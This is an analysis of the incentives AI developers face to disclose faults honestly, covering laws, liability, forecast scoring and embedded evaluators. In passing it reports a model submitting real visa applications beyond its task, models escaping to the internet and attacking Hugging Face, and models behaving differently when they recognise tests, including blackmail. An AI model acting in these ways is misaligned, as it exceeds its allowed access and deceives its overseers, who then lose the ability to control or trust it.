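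Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay buying its products or demand extra protection in their contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Anthropic lost this business by refusing a demand, so the loss shows the commercial risk of taking a public stand, not of admitting uncertainty or failure.

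A developer that is candid before its competitors puts itself at a disadvantage. Competitors can quote its admissions to its customers and learn from its technical reports without publishing any of their own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes to change this with a mutual insurer, owned jointly by the leading developers, that would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. If five members shared every loss equally, each would pay a fifth of the damage from a competitor's hidden fault, so each would want to find it early. But members might also agree to keep the fault secret from everyone else, so the insurer would need some duty to publish what it found.

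### Staff

Employees are often the first to know about a fault, and they can tell journalists. In the earlier example, hiding a fault from a trusting listener was better than admitting it only if the chance of exposure was below about 36%. If ten employees know about the fault and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so admitting it is the better choice. The emails that OpenAI's staff had sent to executives reached the New York Times in roughly this way.

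A reputation for candour also helps a developer recruit. The State of AI describes Coxon, an employee who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation and later resigned. He said that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. One resignation proves little, but a developer that attracts people by warning about danger will employ many who take the warnings seriously, and they are the most likely to object in public if the developer stops being honest.

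### Politicians

Anthropic told investors that its public positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the consequences the company named include investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic did not name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". The company said it expected to keep speaking out about AI policy.

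This was more than a lawyer's precaution, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal district court largely sided with the company and ruled that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech. A divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government punished Anthropic for its policies and opinions, so a developer that only reports a faulty product has less to fear from politicians, though it probably still faces some risk.

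On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the department's website in May and August. The government responded that month. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted it. Nobody processed the applications, and Anthropic discovered them in late September while reviewing its records.

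The next day, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, described the activity as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". In its full statement, printed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the task force told all AI companies that reporting incidents was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate delay. It did not say what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

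A penalty for slow reporting should make developers report faster once they know about an incident. But Anthropic found these applications only because it searched its old records, and it was then publicly accused of fraud. A developer that never searches has nothing to report, and outsiders can't easily tell it from one whose models behaved well. Such penalties work better if they also apply to developers that don't search their records.

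The task force may have noticed this problem. In mid-November, it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory penalties for 12 months for companies that report serious incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of the software company Emergent. An official reportedly said the old approach could discourage companies from sharing information. If the report is accurate, the government went from threatening developers to reassuring them in about five weeks, so a developer planning for 2028 cannot rely on either policy.

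### What the law required in December 2026

In 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American law on disclosure by AI developers. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, but it makes them disclose their evidence and gives public bodies power to check it. New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois follow the same approach. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet them.

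| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where needed |
| Who receives incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office |
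| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What stays confidential | Incident reports, and trade secrets or security details that developers black out | Trade secrets and security details that developers black out | Incident reports and the full technical documents |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | For misleading the regulator, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

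SB 53 forbids large developers to make seriously false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. As worded, the ban covers exaggerating a danger as well as hiding one. It excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer can give its best estimate and turn out to be wrong. This rule comes closest of all the incentives described here to rewarding accuracy for its own sake, but it is a weak incentive. A $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, whereas the European maximum would be $300 million.

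The incident rules also leave large gaps. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research organisation GovAI. Most categories in the state's law require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with one another. GovAI wants the laws to cover near misses and anything models do during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes trying out a "safe harbour", which would protect developers from some penalties if they report early and candidly.

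Confidential reports make it easier for a developer to be frank, because competitors and journalists never see them, but they don't help a hospital choose between two models. Saeri and colleagues therefore argue that confidential reporting should supplement public disclosure, not replace it. They cite evidence that public reporting can change what companies do. When Britain required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar European firms.

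Congress has not overridden state AI laws, although several drafts would. A bipartisan House draft in June would have suspended them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws and impose a duty of care on developers, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Rubenstein argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) that until Congress acts, states have an opportunity and perhaps a moral duty to protect people themselves. The Democrats won both chambers in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to remain for now but thinks the Democrats' win could lead to a federal standard.

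### Would strict liability make developers more candid?

Some people want AI developers to face strict liability, which means paying for the harm their models do even if the developers weren't careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay if the tiger hurts somebody, however good the cage was. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work for AI and could discourage companies from releasing open models. Strict liability would also change what developers gain by being honest, in two opposite ways.

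Under ordinary negligence law, an injured patient has to prove that the developer was careless. The best evidence is often the developer's own test results, so the developer has a reason not to run tests or not to record the results. Strict liability removes much of this reason, because the developer pays whether or not it was careless. It also gives the developer a reason to warn the hospital, since the developer doesn't have to pay for wrong doses that staff catch.

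Under strict liability, however, the only important question for the court is whether the model caused the harm, so a developer that admits this may have lost the case. Suppose each of the hospital's ten wrong doses a week does $10,000 of harm, and only one patient in ten ever traces the mistake to the model. If the developer stays silent, it pays $10,000 a week, or $520,000 over the next year. An admission would end these payments, because staff would start rereading the handwritten letters. But the other nine patients from each past week would also learn whom to sue.

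If the developer finds the fault after one week, those earlier claims come to $90,000, and admitting it is much cheaper than staying silent for a year. After 50 weeks they come to $4.5 million, and silence is cheaper. The two options cost the same at about six weeks. On these invented numbers, which leave out lost sales and any extra damages for concealment, strict liability rewards a developer that looks for faults early and admits them at once, but gives one that finds an old fault a reason to hide it. A safe harbour could weaken that incentive by lowering fines for a developer that comes forward. It should not cancel the patients' compensation, since apology laws that protected what doctors said without requiring anyone to pay compensation had poor results.

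Liability has little effect on the largest dangers. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. A developer worth $100 billion loses the same $100 billion whether it causes that much damage or ten times as much, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to be honest about the worse case. For ordinary harms, though, strict liability would address part of Chakravorti's complaint. Once a developer has to pay for patients' injuries, those injuries become a risk to its shareholders, and securities law gives the developer a reason to tell investors about them.

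The table gives the direction in which each incentive pushes a developer that cares only about its own interests.

| Incentive | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Customers may stop buying a product with a known fault | Understatement or silence |
| Customers and investors may be impressed by a model that sounds dangerously powerful | Overstatement |
| Shareholders can sue over a risk that the prospectus left out | Overstatement, through long lists without probabilities |
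| Shareholders can sue if a company calls a past event hypothetical | Calibrated disclosure |
| Bad news can lower the share price | Understatement |
| Staff can reveal what the company hides | Calibrated disclosure |
| Competitors stay quiet and can exploit a company's admissions | Silence |
| Injured people can use an admission in court | Silence |
| Politicians may punish a company for its warnings or for what it reports | Understatement or silence |
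| SB 53 penalises false statements about catastrophic risk | Calibrated disclosure, though the fines are small |
| Incident laws have high thresholds | Silence about near misses |
| Strict liability, if lawmakers adopt it | Calibrated disclosure of new faults, silence about old ones |

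## How outsiders can tell calibrated from strategic disclosure

Developers face many of these incentives at once, so outsiders can rarely work out why a company made a particular admission. They can more easily check whether its disclosures are calibrated, meaning that what the company publishes, and how confident it sounds, match the evidence it holds, including unfavorable evidence. A disclosure can be both calibrated and strategic, because a company may report accurately to protect its reputation. The important question is whether the company would have said something different if the evidence had been different. This applies the test of warranted trust from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* to company disclosures.

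### Scoring a developer's forecasts

A developer's probabilities are calibrated if events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. If it gives 50 harmful events a 20% chance each, about ten should happen. If 25 happen, the developer has been understating the danger.

A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In a hypothetical example, a developer privately believes there is a 20% chance that its new model will fail seriously within six months.

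| What the developer reports | Score if the model fails | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An honest report has an expected score of (0.2 × 0.64) + (0.8 × 0.04) = 0.16, and no other report has a lower (better) one. If the developer believes the chance is q and reports r, its expected score is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (r − q)². Its report affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals q.

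Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Many rules that look reasonable are not proper. Suppose a developer believes an event has a 20% chance of happening, and its score is the gap between its forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), with lower scores being better. It would expect 0.32 for saying 20% and 0.2 for saying 0%, so it would do best to deny any risk. Squaring the gap makes the rule proper.

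Outsiders need many forecasts before the score can reliably distinguish honest developers from strategic ones. On a single forecast, a developer that believes its model has a 20% chance of failing but reports 5% has an 80% chance of scoring better than one that honestly reports 20%, because it scores better whenever the model doesn't fail. Over 20 independent forecasts, its chance of scoring better overall falls to about 21%, and over 100 to about 3%.

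The Brier score also barely penalises developers for understating the risk of rare disasters. A developer that believes the risk is one in 1,000 but says one in a million worsens its expected score by only about 0.1%. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, the same understatement would worsen it by about 75%, because that rule heavily penalises forecasters when something they called nearly impossible happens. No rule helps much with Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, because nobody would be left to score it if that happened.

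Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful either. The developer in the hospital example could say that each summary has a 1% chance of containing a wrong dose. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, because ten of the 1,000 summaries are wrong each week, but staff couldn't tell from it that they should reread the handwritten letters.

### Turning a vague admission into claims

Nobody can score "We do not fully understand our models". It has no date or probability, and it does not name an event that would show it was wrong. A developer that understood 99% of its model could say it as truthfully as one that understood 1%. The same company could break the admission into claims like these, in which the numbers are invented:

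| What the developer might mean | A claim that outsiders could score |
|---|---|
| We cannot predict what the model will do in new situations | "We are 90% sure that our researchers will correctly predict whether the model breaks its rules on 140 to 160 of 200 new prompts." |
| Our tests may miss faults | "There is a 20% chance that within six months of release someone will report a serious fault that our tests missed." |
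| The model may behave well because it recognises a test | "There is a 30% chance that it will threaten blackmail in over 5% of runs once we suppress its signs of recognising the test." |

Before the six months begin, someone other than the developer should decide what counts as a serious fault. Otherwise the developer could improve its score by calling every fault minor.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a related approach, in which outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is now examining four such claims at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted this during internal use. The claim doesn't include a probability, so it can't be given a Brier score, but one clear attempt would refute it.

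### Whether bad news comes out as fully and as fast

Outsiders can compare how long a company takes to publish good and bad results, provided they count from the first evidence of each result. A company that counts only from when it is certain will nearly always look prompt. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after making the connection, but about eight weeks after its staff first saw a model reach the internet without permission.

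Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems that assessors find before the assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it holds back only bad news, because good results need no fixing. A fixed deadline would at least stop a company from extending the delay whenever a finding was embarrassing.

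Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each developer on 100 questions about what it has made public. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, although new questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their models after release.

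OpenAI's entry shows how a company can disclose something without answering the question. One question in the index is which of seven methods a developer uses to obtain training data, such as crawling the web, buying licences or collecting data from its own products. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* found that OpenAI described some methods but did not clearly state which ones it used.

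The index measures whether information is public, so a high score would not show that a developer's disclosures were calibrated. A developer could answer all 100 questions and still leave out its worst test result.

### Whether the company set the rules first

A company that decides what to report after seeing its results can mislead people without publishing anything false. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of attempts, and its developer runs five tests of 20 attempts each and publishes only the best one. Each test has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finding no misbehaviour, so the developer has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.64⁵) of getting at least one test with no failures, which it can truthfully report.

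Medical researchers guard against selective reporting by registering a trial, and the outcome it will measure, before it begins. An AI developer could likewise publish a list of the tests it will run and the results that would make it delay a release. Outsiders could then ask about any listed test missing from the system card.

Thresholds set in advance also give outsiders something definite to dispute. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research too much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed that threshold. Without the threshold, both could have called the risk low without anyone seeing that they disagreed.

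### Whether every audience hears the same thing

METR could make this judgment because it read both the private and public versions of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public version said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

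The public sentence may have been true, and Anthropic had a reason for leaning towards the lower side. But it sounded more certain than the private report, and the uncertainty it left out all pointed towards a more worrying answer. Companies can reasonably give regulators or evaluators details that they keep from competitors, but they should express the same degree of confidence in public as in private.

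Anyone can compare public statements, such as a prospectus and a blog post, or the two descriptions of the July attack that OpenAI published on the same day. Only someone who is allowed to see a developer's private statements can compare them with its public ones.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

METR's review of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders unusually good evidence about what the models did. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher working for METR read about 1,300 transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning, mostly with the help of AI. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in, and provided the larger set after METR pointed out the gaps.

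However, OpenAI limited the review to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The review excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of an OpenAI system, the company's safeguards and the company's own investigation. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Because the two reports came out on the same day, a reader might have assumed that METR had confirmed OpenAI's account of what its staff knew, but METR had investigated only the models.

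The evidence about the models was also limited. METR could not run the main model involved. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that Sol's analysis was misleading. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

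In October 2026, Anthropic went further and let six METR employees work in its offices with access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

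These redactions can be extensive. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's account of what it implies.

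On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. They publish their own findings, though OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information or delay publication. Apollo has six people there for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may request redactions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Goodfire, by contrast, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

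Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. The restriction is serious because an internal-only model led the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in such a model, it would report them to the committee but could not make them public.

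| | What the developer can keep out of the published report | What evaluators can tell readers about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| METR on the Hugging Face attack | Any non-public information | Whether OpenAI removed anything important |
| METR on Anthropic's research speed | Any non-public information | Whether findings depended on what Anthropic removed |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, and anything employees say that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How redactions affect its conclusions, and when OpenAI refuses to confirm something |
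| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results about internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The employees who warned executives about poor monitoring might not have spoken to an assessor under that rule. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for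 such programmes exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

An evaluator's report is less useful if the evaluator is reluctant to criticise the company. Olson reports that sceptics reject METR as a judge of Anthropic because of financial and personal ties between the two. Olson also reports that many safety organisations employ former staff of the leading developers and use their models for free. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also shares a research centre with some of those employees. Accountants would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

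Written rules on conflicts of interest do not yet remove every reason an evaluator might go easy on an AI company. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may also go easy on a company to be invited back, even if nobody involved has a financial interest. OpenAI's own rules for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may close some of these gaps but not remove the hope of another invitation.

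METR confirmed this last worry in its report on the Hugging Face attack. It wrote that it depends on good relationships with companies. It knew that its findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stood by its substantive conclusions. It took no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models for the investigation.

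The best reply to the sceptics is that METR has criticised these companies in public. METR (2026) said in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of its models automating AI research, and that it expected the company to revise the report. Its November review disputed whether Anthropic had stayed below its own warning threshold. An evaluator that simply protected Anthropic would not have made either criticism. These examples cannot show what METR decided not to say, but they are better evidence about its independence than a list of its friendships.

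Defenders can also point out that few people outside this small community know how to test a frontier model. Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise as well as independence, and says they should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which has its own commercial interests but does not owe its existence to the AI safety movement.

Using several evaluators helps only if they would not all make the same mistake. If four evaluators each had an independent 30% chance of playing down a bad finding, the chance that all four would do so would be less than 1% (0.3⁴). If they share friends, donors and a wish to be invited back, that chance could be much closer to 30%. OpenAI's four assessors are mostly studying different questions, so they will rarely be able to correct one another.

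Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic, as SE Gyges points out, can withdraw METR's authority at any time. A public body could choose and pay the evaluators and guarantee their access by law. Some evaluators would still have friends at the companies, but they would no longer need a company's goodwill to be allowed back in.
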